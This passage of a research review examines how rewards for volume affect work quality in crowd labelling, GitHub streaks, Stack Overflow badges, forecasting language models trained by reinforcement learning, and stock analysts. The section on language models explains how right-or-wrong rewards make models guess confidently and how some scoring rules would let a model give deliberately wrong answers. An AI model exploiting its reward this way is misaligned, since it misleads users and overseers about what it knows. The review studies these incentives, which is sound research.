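| Hourly earnings | $5.58 | $4.80 | $4.80 |

Workers paid per graph completed the most graphs and spent the least time on each. They missed more real dips than workers paid per minute, and a larger share of their boxes were wrong. They were therefore worse at telling planets from noise, which corresponds to lower resolution in forecasting. These differences were only 4 or 5 percentage points overall, but on the hardest graphs the per-graph group found by far the fewest dips.

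These losses might have been larger without the researchers' precautions, which required workers to spend at least five seconds on each graph and limited them to eight boxes per graph. Many workers also said they had stopped because they were unsure of the quality of their work, and some of them feared it would be rejected.

The per-box rate rewarded workers for reporting a planet, much as the bonus for bold forecasts in the earlier example rewarded extreme probabilities. Workers paid per box drew about 40% more boxes per graph than those paid per minute, and their boxes were the least reliable at every level of difficulty.

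The table also supports paying by volume in some cases. Each graph cost the requester 3.3 cents at the per-graph rate and about 4.6 cents at the per-minute rate. Judging by these averages, workers paid per graph found about 27% more real dips per dollar, so a requester with far more graphs than money might reasonably prefer to pay that way. A requester who needed to find every planet in a small set would have to weigh paying for slower work against paying several quick workers to check each graph.

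### Higher rates and quotas

Raising the pay per task does not necessarily make the work worse. Mason and Watts (2009), whose experiments Mao and colleagues summarize, varied the pay per task on Mechanical Turk and let workers decide how many tasks to do. Workers on higher rates did more tasks, but the quality was no better. Mason and Watts suggested that workers treat whatever payment they are offered as the standard for what is fair. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes this as an anchoring effect.

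These workers could respond to a higher piece rate by working longer, so they did not have to spend less time on each task. The loss of care that the multitask model might imply is more of a concern when time is short. One worker surveyed for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) said that extremely high pay causes people to rush to finish as many tasks as possible before other workers take the rest.

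Mason and Watts also compared a piece rate with a quota, under which workers were paid only after completing a bundle of tasks. Workers put in more effort and completed more tasks under the quota. Both schemes reward volume, so the effect of such a reward can depend on how the sponsor counts the work.

The standard example in favour of piece rates outside crowd work is the Safelite Glass Corporation, which installs car windshields. Mao and colleagues, summarising a study by Lazear (2000), report that the firm became 44% more productive when it replaced hourly wages with piece rates, and that its workers earned more. However, Safelite also had a policy that discouraged poor work.

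*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how researchers collect labels for language data, recommends hourly rates based on observed completion times, because a flat payment per item encourages speed. But *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* points out that a company supplying the workers may impose its own productivity quotas, which would give them a reason to hurry even if the client paid by the hour.

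People can also produce more for reasons other than money. In the image-labelling experiment in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), workers labelled more images when the task was presented as meaningful, and quality did not change significantly. When the task was made to seem pointless, quality fell but quantity stayed the same. Encouraging people to do more therefore need not make them careless, at least when the encouragement gives them a reason to value the work.

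### When a bonus for quality helps

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) tested whether paying for quality improves it. In the first experiment, 1,000 workers looked for 20 spelling errors that the researchers had planted in an article. Each was offered 50 cents. One group could earn another dollar by finding 75% of the errors that other workers found, a second received the extra dollar unconditionally, and a third had no bonus.

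Workers offered the conditional bonus found 1.3 more errors on average than workers without a bonus. The unconditional $1 bonus had the same effect, but total pay averaged $1.50 per worker, compared with about 97 cents with the conditional bonus.

The researchers also told half the workers in each group that finding a single error would guarantee the basic payment. Among workers offered no bonus, those with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer errors than those without it. Ho and colleagues infer that people on Mechanical Turk usually behave as if their pay depended on quality, because they know a requester may reject their work. A forecaster guaranteed a flat payment per forecast resembles the workers with the guarantee more than ordinary crowd workers, so most crowd-work experiments may understate the harm from such a payment.

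A later experiment found that a bonus had to be large enough for workers to care about it. Adding a 5-cent bonus to the 50 cents made little difference to the number of errors workers found, but across all the amounts tested, each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more errors found. Requiring workers to find every error that others had found produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some gave up.

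The effect of the bonus also depended on the task.

| Task | Workers | Did slower workers do better? | Effect of a $1 bonus for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling errors | 1,000 | Yes, by 0.42 errors a minute | 1.3 more errors found |
| Comparing 20 pairs of images | 800 invited | Yes, by 0.17 correct answers a minute | More correct answers than in any other group |
| Transcribing handwriting | 220 | No | No clear effect; accuracy was already 95% |
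| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | No | No clear effect; accuracy was 75% without a bonus |

Ho and colleagues conclude that paying for quality helps only if effort can improve the work. They suggest that requesters first run a small trial at a fixed rate and check whether people who take longer do better. A forecasting sponsor could do the same, but would have to compare people on the same questions. Forecasters may spend longer on harder questions, so simply comparing time and score could make research seem to worsen forecasts.

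Forecasting questions probably also differ in how much effort improves the answer. An hour of reading may greatly improve a forecast about a bill before parliament but do little for a forecast of next month's exchange rate. Volume rewards should reduce accuracy less on questions like the exchange rate, because forecasters lose less by rushing them.

Other experiments had mixed results. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, by Yin, Chen and Sun, found that the size of a quality bonus did not by itself affect effort or quality. Ho and colleagues note that the smallest bonus in that experiment was four times the basic pay and that every group had a bonus, so all the bonuses may have been large enough to work.

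In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen compared 14 social and financial schemes and reported that workers performed best when their pay depended on anticipating other workers' answers. A forecasting sponsor could use such a scheme before any question resolves. But it would reward forecasters for predicting the crowd, including its mistakes, and give anyone with private information a reason to keep it out of their forecast.

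### Paying people to leave questions blank

A flat payment per answer gives workers a reason to guess. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) designed a payment rule that encourages workers to skip a question unless their confidence exceeds a threshold T. The requester hides some questions with known answers among the rest and calculates the payment from those alone. The payment starts at a small sum. Each correct answer multiplies it by 1/T, each skipped question leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero.

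If a worker thinks an answer has probability p of being right, giving it therefore multiplies the expected payment by p/T, so the worker expects to gain only if p is greater than T. In Shah and Zhou's example, T is 50% and there are three hidden test questions. The payment starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct answer to these questions, up to 80 cents, but one wrong answer reduces it to zero.

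They compare this with an additive rule, which pays a third of the 80 cents for each correct answer and half as much for each skipped one. Someone who guesses at random between two options earns an average of 40 cents under the additive rule and 10 cents under the multiplicative one. Skipping every question earns the same amounts.

Shah and Zhou prove that their rule is the only one that encourages skipping in this way and also pays the minimum to a worker who gets every attempted test question wrong. They also prove that leaving every question blank can be the best choice for a worker who knows nothing only if the sponsor pays more than the minimum for it.

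They tested the rule on nine Mechanical Turk tasks involving images, text and speech. For each task, 35 workers used an ordinary form that paid a fixed amount per correct answer, 35 could skip questions under the multiplicative rule, and 35 could also state how confident they were. This gave 945 worker-task pairs. Workers in the second and third groups got a much smaller share of their attempted answers wrong, and the total cost was usually the same or lower.

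Some of this improvement is automatic, because workers who skip the questions they find hard will make fewer mistakes on the rest. Shah and Zhou therefore combined the answers of 3 to 11 workers by majority vote on the five multiple-choice tasks. The combined answers were usually more accurate when workers could skip, and in many cases the error rate fell by half or more. This is better evidence that discouraging guesses improved the final answers. But workers in the new groups had both a new payment rule and a new form, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the payment from that of the "I'm not sure" button.

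The rule would need changes before a sponsor could use it for forecasts. A wrong label is usually a mistake, but a good forecaster expects some likely events not to happen. Someone who correctly gives a 90% chance to each of 20 independent events has only a 12% chance of seeing all of them occur. If one failure cancelled the payment, a cautious forecaster might skip questions they had useful information about. Forecasters can also express uncertainty by answering 55% or 60%, and many such forecasts combined may still improve the crowd forecast.

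### Removing the streak counter on GitHub

Platforms often reward activity with public recognition instead of money. In May 2016 GitHub, a site where programmers share and work on code, removed two counters from users' profiles without warning. The counters had shown a user's current and longest runs of consecutive days with a contribution. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs, 2020) compared the activity of 433,138 developers before and after the change.

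Long streaks became less common after the counters disappeared. Among streaks of at least 14 days, 4.4% of those that began in early 2016 lasted more than 100 days, compared with 2.0% of those that began in early 2017. Developers who had signed up to write code on 100 consecutive days also abandoned many of their streaks soon after the change. But others still reached 100 days and then stopped almost immediately, which suggests that a personal target can work without a public counter.

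The counters had also encouraged small daily contributions. Within streaks of at least 60 days, developers made only one contribution on 36% of days in the year before the change and 32% in the year after, a difference of two to three days over a 60-day streak. Single contributions were most common near the end of long streaks, where their share fell from over 40% of days before the change to about 36% after it. Most single-contribution days therefore seem to have had other causes, although the developers who kept up long streaks after the change may have differed from those who did so before.

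The change in weekend work is harder to measure because the estimates, though all negative, vary with the method. Over the full year, the weekend share of contributions fell by 0.09 percentage points across all developers and by about 0.3 points among those with long streaks. Looking only at active developers in the weeks around the change, Moldon and colleagues estimate a fall of 2.4 to 9.9 points, depending on how many weeks they include.

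Moldon and colleagues suspect that contributions made to preserve a streak were not very productive, but they did not measure the quality of the code. Their study shows that a streak counter can change when and how often people work, but not that their work gets worse. To find out whether streaks make forecasts worse, a forecasting platform would need to compare the forecasts people make to preserve a streak with their other forecasts on similar questions.

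### Badges on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, awards badges for reaching set amounts of activity. In *Steering User Behavior with Badges*, Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues studied whether people change what they do as they approach a badge. Their model, as *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2020) describes it, compares the mix of a user's actions before and after a badge, and they used it to show that badges affected how users voted. This is evidence about how much users did and what kinds of actions they took, but it doesn't establish whether their votes were good.

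Later work found a weaker effect. Hoernle (2020), in *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites*, analysed thousands of Stack Overflow users and concluded that most were indifferent to badges but contributed a lot anyway. Some earlier findings may be partly due to a statistical illusion that Hoernle calls phantom steering.

Activity can peak around a badge even if the badge doesn't motivate users. Suppose a user who doesn't care about badges edits one post a day for nine days and 31 posts on the tenth. If one of these 40 edits happens to earn a badge, there is a 31-in-40 chance that it was made on the tenth day. A researcher who lines up users by the day they earned a badge will therefore tend to find a burst of activity on that day.

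Wang, Chen and Hassan (2018), in *How Do Users Revise Answers on Technical Q&A Websites?*, did examine quality. They studied about 3.9 million revisions to answers on Stack Overflow, which offered badges for revising 80, 100 or 500 posts. Users made far more revisions than usual on the days they earned these badges, and a quarter of them made no more revisions after their first badge. The same illusion could partly explain the burst on badge days, but it would not alone explain why so many users then stopped.

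Wang and colleagues measured poor quality by rollbacks, in which someone restores the earlier version of an answer. A revision was more likely to be rolled back if its author had made unusually many revisions that day. Revisions on those days were also more often small changes to the text, as one would expect if people were looking for easy ways to raise their count.

Fewer than one in 200 recorded changes were rolled back, so even a large proportional increase would affect few revisions, though some bad revisions probably went unnoticed. Users were not randomly assigned to have busy days, so the badges may not have caused the extra errors. Wang and colleagues suggest counting only revisions that have not been rolled back. The nearest equivalent in forecasting would be to count a forecast towards a badge only if it met some standard after the question resolved.

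### From labels to forecasts

A sponsor may wait months to score a forecast, whereas a requester can check a spelling correction immediately. Labelling projects often check quality by including test questions with known answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) analyses a contract that pays a fixed salary plus a bonus for passing such a test. A forecasting sponsor could instead withhold part of the payment until a randomly chosen set of questions resolves.

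Forecast quality also takes longer to measure because outcomes depend partly on chance. To detect the 0.06 gap between the Brier scores of forecasters A and B, the research firm would need about 50 resolved questions, assuming that the events are independent and both forecasters answer the same questions. The gap would then be about twice its standard error. Detecting a smaller loss, such as the one among the planet hunters, could take many more questions. An operator could therefore make forecasts carelessly for some time before a sponsor had good evidence of it.

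Ordinary crowd workers may also be poor subjects for a direct test. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of ways to reward honest beliefs, repeatedly notes that participants in such studies did barely better than random guessing. If people have almost no forecasting skill, a volume reward can't reduce their resolution much, and an experiment that found no effect would be weak evidence about skilled forecasters.

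Randomly assigning people to a payment scheme also doesn't show how the scheme affects who takes part. *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (2026) describes an experiment in which some data-entry workers choose between a fixed 10 cents and 3 cents for each correctly typed sentence. Forecasters make a similar choice when they decide which platform to join. Paying per forecast could attract people who forecast quickly, even if it did not change how any individual worked.

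The biggest gap in this evidence is on calibration. The planet hunters, proofreaders and transcribers gave no probabilities, and the GitHub and Stack Overflow studies had none to examine. Shah and Zhou's study comes closest, because one group stated levels of confidence, and answers with higher confidence were more often correct. This shows that the levels had some resolution, but not that they were calibrated.

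## What language models learn when answering is rewarded

Unlike the crowd workers, a language model can attach a probability to every answer. Researchers can also train copies of the same model on different rewards and compare them on the same questions. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that rewards a model for the number of forecasts it makes. The published experiments instead vary the reward for a single answer, including how the reward for a wrong answer compares with the reward for not answering.

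### How an outcome changes a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning on resolved questions, which Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, describe for yes-or-no forecasts. They choose events that took place after the model's original training data ended, so the model can't have memorized the outcomes. Training on each question has four steps:

1. The model receives the question and news from before a cutoff date.
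2. It writes out some reasoning and a probability, and repeats this several times from scratch (four times in their experiment).
3. A program scores each probability against the outcome.
4. The training software adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to produce the reasoning and forecasts that scored above the group's average, and less likely to produce the others.

Suppose the four forecasts are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the reward is minus the squared error, and the event happens. The rewards are −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, which average −0.30. The 80% forecast is 0.26 above the average and the 20% forecast is 0.34 below it, so the model shifts towards higher forecasts on questions like this one. The shift may reflect luck on a single question, but over thousands of questions the forecasts that gain most are those closest to how often such events happen.

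Turtel and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions with the log score as the reward. On 293 Metaculus questions, its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 and its expected calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.104. It also beat a model about seven times its size that had not received this training, which had a Brier score of 0.211 and a calibration error of 0.191. Rewarding good probabilities can therefore improve both accuracy and calibration.

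### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

Developers often train models on a simpler reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it answers "I don't know" to those 40, it earns 60 points. If it guesses, it averages 64 points and 36 wrong answers. Guessing earns more on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero. The reward is also the same whether the model presents an answer as certain or as a guess, so it doesn't train the model to express uncertainty.

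Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of grading helps explain why models still state plausible falsehoods after training. They asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Nine of the ten popular language model tests they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

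A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a correct answer earns 1, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ, then a model with probability p of being right expects

p − λ(1 − p)

from answering. This is above zero when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). To make a model answer only above a confidence threshold t, the sponsor therefore sets the penalty at t/(1 − t). Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the threshold and the penalty in the instructions, so that one model can adapt to different thresholds. The multiplicative payment that Shah and Zhou designed for crowd workers serves the same purpose.

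A volume reward works against the penalty. If every answer, right or wrong, also earns a bonus v, answering pays when

p > (λ − v) / (1 + λ)

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer if confidence is above | The same, with a bonus of 1 per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Always answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% |

The bonus does the most harm when the penalty for errors is small. With a penalty of 3, it leads a model to answer questions even when its chance of being right is barely above 50%. With a penalty of 9, the bonus lowers the confidence needed to answer by only 10 percentage points.

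Subtracting v from a model's reward for each blank changes its choices in exactly the same way as adding v for each answer. Experiments that reward or punish "I don't know" are therefore indirect evidence on volume rewards. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, build the penalty λ into training and treat it as adjustable, suggesting 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. A bonus for answering should push models in the opposite direction, although these experiments didn't test one.

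A model forecasting a yes-or-no event has less need to abstain, because it can express ignorance as a probability. Its incentive to answer then depends on the score for a blank. If the reward is minus the squared error, a blank worth 0 scores better on average than any forecast of an uncertain event. If a blank scores −0.25, the same as a 50% forecast, an honest forecast is on average at least as good as a blank. If a blank scores −1, no forecast can score worse than a blank.

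*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) scored a missing forecast as −1 during training and as the equivalent of −0.25 when evaluating the finished models. The training reward therefore gives a model a strong incentive to make a forecast, but no extra reward for making a second one. The model still does best on the first forecast by reporting the probability it believes.

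### Adding a score for stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured how a right-or-wrong reward affects calibration. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the models often lacked the information they needed.

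One copy earned 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The other also stated its confidence q that the answer was correct, and lost the squared error of that confidence:

reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one

The researchers trained another pair of copies on mathematics problems. The expected calibration error in the table measures the gap between the stated confidence and the share of answers that were correct.

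| | Untrained | Right-or-wrong reward | Same reward plus confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: correct answers | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics: correct answers | 56.1% | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Mathematics: calibration error | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Six other tests, after HotpotQA training: correct answers | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
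| Six other tests, after HotpotQA training: calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Calibration improved on the training tasks even with the right-or-wrong reward. This was probably because the model got more answers right, since its stated confidence became no more informative. On HotpotQA, its Brier score and calibration error were both 0.37, the same as for a model that answered 63% of questions correctly and always gave 100% confidence. On the six other tests, where training hardly changed the share of correct answers, calibration got worse.

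The comparison is somewhat unfair to the right-or-wrong reward, because the copy trained on it had no practice at stating confidence before the evaluation. Damani and colleagues also trained a second model to judge the first one's answers, which reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA to 0.07. A sponsor who has trained a model on the right-or-wrong reward can therefore repair much of its calibration afterwards, but must then run two models. On the six other tests, however, the error with the second model was still 0.24.

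The point for a correct answer in the combined formula removes the incentive to give wrong answers on purpose. If the model were only penalized for the squared error of its confidence, it could deliberately give a wrong answer, state 0% confidence and lose nothing, while an honest guess with a 50% chance of being right would lose 0.25 on average. With the point added, an honest answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p², so the model always does best by giving the most likely answer. This would not hold if the log score replaced the squared error, because an honest 50% guess would then have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, less than the zero for a deliberate error. Forecasts of a fixed yes-or-no event don't have this problem, because the model can't choose which event it is scored on.

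### When models answer too little

The strongest training evidence for rewarding attempts comes from questions without a fixed list of outcomes, such as who will become Ukraine's next prime minister. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to write about 52,000 such questions from news articles. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give one answer and the probability that it was correct, and compared three rewards on 207 later questions.

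The first reward gave the model a point for each correct answer. The model's stated confidence was then so poorly calibrated that it would have scored better by stating 0% every time. The second was the combined reward of Damani and colleagues, which Chandak and colleagues call a Brier score. It led to much better probabilities but a smaller gain in correct answers. The model trained with it answered "Unknown" with a confidence near zero in about 40% of its attempts.

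Low-confidence answers earn very little under this second reward. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.1² = 0.01, compared with 0 for "Unknown". The model therefore has little incentive to look for a plausible answer, and training gives it little feedback on which of its guesses were good.

Chandak and colleagues' third reward added another point for a correct answer, which raised the expected reward of the 10% guess to 0.11. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The model gave more correct answers than with the second reward, and its Brier score was no worse.

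The extra point does not depend on the stated probability, so it gives the model no reason to exaggerate its confidence. Only correct answers earn the point, so it is not a pure volume reward. A flat bonus for any named answer would also discourage "Unknown", but it would reward a random name as much as a well-chosen one. For yes-or-no questions, where half of all blind guesses are right, Chandak and colleagues used the squared-error score alone.

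### Overconfidence from the training procedure

A proper score can still produce overconfident forecasts if the training software distorts it. In the standard version of the group method, the software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening and the model makes two forecasts, 0% and 20%. If the event doesn't happen, the 0% forecast does better by 0.04. If it does happen, the 0% forecast does worse by 0.36. On average, the 20% forecast does better by 0.04. But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation makes every win count equally, whatever the margin. The 0% forecast wins 80% of the time, so training pushes the model towards 0%. Prizes for rank cause a similar distortion in human contests, because they also depend more on who wins than on the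 margin.

In 2025, Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions. When training included the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. One answer ended "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1". Without the division, 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme, though some answers contained gibberish or switched into Chinese.

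Their best system avoided the division, added 100,000 computer-generated training questions and combined seven forecasts per question. On 1,265 later questions, it had a Brier score of 0.190 and a calibration error of 0.062, compared with 0.215 and 0.089 for the untrained model. Polymarket's prices did better than both, at 0.151 and 0.043.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) found that the division worsened the Brier score on questions with several possible outcomes but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely occurred. An evaluation that counted only correct answers would have missed the damage. The paper also shows mathematically that, with several outcomes, the distortion can cause overconfidence, flatten the probabilities or move probability from one outcome to another.

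### Five scoring rules on the same questions

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison of forecasting rewards, in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions and tested them on 965 others. The questions came from news between July 2024 and January 2026, and each copy received summaries of articles published before the forecast date.

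Each copy had a different proper scoring rule as its reward. Besides the log and Brier scores, the researchers used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the length of the forecast vector (p, 1 − p), √(p² + (1 − p)²). The other two rules belong to a family that gives more weight to errors in one part of the probability scale. Beta(2,8) emphasizes low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasizes probabilities near 50%.

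Every copy trained for 200 steps, with 32 questions per step and eight forecasts per question. In the evaluation, each copy made five forecasts per question, and the table covers all 4,825. Answer length is in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. "Missing" is the share of answers without a usable probability.

| Reward | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Log score | Ranking (AUC) | Answer length | Missing |
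|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | −0.5132 | 0.7407 | 454 | 0.00% |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | −0.5185 | 0.7511 | 1,089 | 0.00% |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | −0.5273 | 0.7353 | 363 | 0.02% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | −0.5223 | 0.7372 | 790 | 0.00% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | −0.5536 | 0.7366 | 2,692 | 0.27% |
| None (untrained) | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | −0.5585 | 0.7248 | 663 | 0.02% |

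The ranking measure is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't, so 0.5 would mean no ability to separate them. It is therefore close to a measure of resolution. All five rewards improved it only slightly, while four of them cut the calibration error by about half or more. Most of the gain from training seems to have come from better calibration, though the Brier reward also improved ranking by a nontrivial amount.

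The table reports one training run per reward, so small differences between the rows are unreliable. When the researchers repeated the log and Brier conditions three times each, the average Brier scores were 0.1651 and 0.1662, reversing the order in the table, and the two rewards tied on the ranking measure. The log reward still produced better calibration, with an average error of 0.043, compared with 0.066 for the Brier reward.

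Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to divide the improvements into less bias (forecasts that are too high or too low on average), more information about the outcomes, and less random noise. The Brier reward added more information, and the log reward removed more noise. Both differences persisted in the repeated runs. A sponsor who buys one forecast per question has more reason to prefer low noise than one who averages many forecasts of each question, because averaging cancels much of the noise.

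The choice of scoring rule may also affect how stable training is. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post by the forecasting company Mantic, describes training the same model on about 10,000 questions. Mantic found training more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, perhaps because the Brier score limits the penalty for any one forecast.

Longer answers were not better in the five-rule experiment. The Beta(8,8) copy wrote about seven times as much as the spherical copy but had a worse Brier score and was less well calibrated. The log copy wrote about a third less than the untrained model and was much better calibrated. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of length, since the reward changed as well.

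The experiment did not directly test volume rewards, because all five copies trained on the same number of questions and none could earn more by answering extra ones. Each reward rule, however, penalized a missing answer at least as much as the worst valid forecast. With the Brier reward, replacing a blank with a forecast of 50% raised the score by 0.75, while training improved the average score by only about 0.02. But the untrained model already gave a usable probability 99.98% of the time, so the penalty could change very little.

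### Paying a model by the forecast

In these experiments, adding a flat bonus for each forecast would usually have no effect. Adding 1 to each of the four rewards in the first example also raises their average by 1, so each forecast is as far above or below the average as before. The bonus would matter only when some attempts were blank.

Summing scores would matter much more if a model with a fixed number of tokens could choose how many questions to answer. Training would then favour attempts with many hasty forecasts, just as a summed score favoured the hasty forecaster with ten hours to spend. Researchers could test this with existing methods, but no one seems to have published such a test. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends a related check, which is to report whether more frequent rewards during training change calibration as well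 as accuracy.

The nearest design is that of Ye and colleagues, whose agent forecasts the same event on several dates and has its scores added up. Their training set had 1,028 events but 3,965 combinations of event and date. On each date the agent searches the news available by then and makes a fresh forecast. Training on several dates consistently gave better results than training on one date per event. The best version improved the Brier score on 230 later events from 0.731 to 0.626. (These scores add up the errors over all possible outcomes, so they are higher than those for yes-or-no questions.)

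This is a point in favour of volume as a source of training data, since one resolved event can teach a model several lessons, but it isn't evidence for rewarding volume. The researchers fixed the schedule, so the agent couldn't raise its reward by adding forecasts. Each score was also a penalty, so extra forecasts would have lowered the total.

In 2025, Turtel and colleagues compared betting on every question with betting selectively. In a simulation, their best system bought one share in each of 1,265 Polymarket questions, on whichever side its forecast implied was underpriced, and made a profit of $52 on an outlay of $433. Restricting it to bets whose expected profit exceeded its own calibration error kept almost all of the profit and avoided a set of losing bets. Nearly all the profit came from markets priced between 40% and 60%. Where prices were close to 0% or 100%, the system did no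 better than chance, so requiring it to bet on every market added many trades but little information.

### Computation per question

A volume reward may also reduce the computation an agent uses for each question. No study seems to have varied the number of questions under a fixed total budget, but several have varied the effort on each question.

*FutureSim* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT 5.5 at five levels of reasoning effort in a simulation that replays past news. More effort improved both the share of correct answers and the Brier skill score, which is positive if the forecasts beat a reference forecast and negative if they do worse. The largest gain came from moving from no reasoning to some, and the benefit levelled off at the highest settings. A volume reward that moved the model from the highest setting to the next one down would therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, while one that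 eliminated reasoning would reduce it a lot.

When models answered without reasoning, their skill score was extremely poor, but their share of correct answers fell much less. The researchers infer that reasoning is particularly important for calibration, and they observed models spending many tokens on deciding which probability to state. These results conflict with economic theory, which predicts that hurried forecasters will make vaguer forecasts without overstating their confidence. Among the research firm's three forecasters, a hurried B seems to become more like the overconfident C than like A, who always gives the base rate.

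How much haste worsens an agent's forecasts also depends on how the agent organizes its work. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) compares two agents built on GPT-5.4 on 90 Polymarket questions. At low reasoning effort, an agent that only thinks and searches became markedly worse, while one that follows a structured breakdown of the question stayed fairly stable. At medium and high effort, the structured agent was more accurate and used substantially fewer searches. A sponsor might therefore get more forecasts from the same budget, without making them much worse, by first improving the agent's procedure.

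More reasoning does not always improve calibration. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), which compares reasoning budgets from zero to about 2,000 tokens, argues that larger budgets make models overconfident. Damani and colleagues found that more reasoning helped, but much less than changing the training reward. When they asked the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty, its average answer grew from 92 to 224 tokens, but its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with a confidence score had an error of 0.09 with 113 tokens and 0.03 with 249. Operators who have to keep answers short may therefore improve calibration more by choosing a better training reward than by adding tokens.

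Gathering evidence seems to matter more. Mantic's experiment used a version of Metaculus's baseline score, on which a 50% forecast scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. With the company's research summaries and forecasting tools, the untrained model scored 38.6 and the trained one 45.8. A model trained without either never reached the untrained model's 38.6. In Chandak and colleagues' experiments, supplying relevant news passages raised the share of correct answers by 9 to 18%, but the gains levelled off after five passages. These results suggest that an agent under pressure to produce more forecasts should cut its research last, but that it can stop researching well before it has read everything.

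Forecasting more questions is a better use of computation than forecasting the same question repeatedly, provided that the questions are equally valuable and their news summaries already exist. In the five-rule experiment, the Brier-trained copy scored 0.1655 with one forecast per question and 0.1610 with the median of five. Because 28.5% of the test questions resolved Yes, stating that base rate every time would have scored 0.204. One forecast therefore improves on the base rate by 0.038, and the median of five by 0.043. Using those five attempts on five different questions would give a total improvement of about 0.19. *Future-as-Label* also supports this, because taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model barely improved its Brier score on Metaculus questions and slightly worsened its calibration.

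The cheapest way to raise volume is to put many questions into one prompt. *Judged in Company* (2026) examines this practice in tasks where models grade texts or judge whether they are harmful. With five items in a prompt, 9 to 16% of decisions differed from those the same model made on single items, and with fifty, 12 to 23% did. Even when a model had been sure of its decision on a single item, regrouping the items changed the decision in 6 to 21% of cases. Changed decisions are not necessarily worse, and these tasks differ from forecasting, so a sponsor would need to score batched and single forecasts on the same resolved questions before relying on either.

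## Records of human forecasters who answer more or fewer questions

The experiments on crowd workers lasted minutes or hours, and the training experiments involved no human forecasters. Stock analysts, tournament entrants and users of forecasting platforms have made hundreds of thousands of recorded forecasts about real events, in some cases over several years. These records show whether people who forecast more also forecast better. But nobody assigned how many forecasts each person made, so those who made many may also have been keener, better informed or less busy than those who made few.

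### A stock analyst's day

Stock analysts forecast companies' annual earnings per share, sometimes for several companies on the same day. In *Decision Fatigue and Heuristic Analyst Forecasts*, Hirshleifer, Levi and colleagues (2018) examined 386,924 of these forecasts from 2002 to 2015. They measured an analyst's relative accuracy by subtracting the analyst's error from the median error of all analysts covering the same company at about the same time, then dividing by the standard deviation of the errors. If the median error was 5 cents a share and the standard deviation was 4 cents, an analyst who was off by 3 cents had a relative accuracy of 0.5.

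| Place in the analyst's day | Relative accuracy | Forecasts between the analyst's previous figure and the consensus | Forecasts that repeated the analyst's previous figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.48 | 28% | 57% |
| Second | 0.39 | 30% | 64% |
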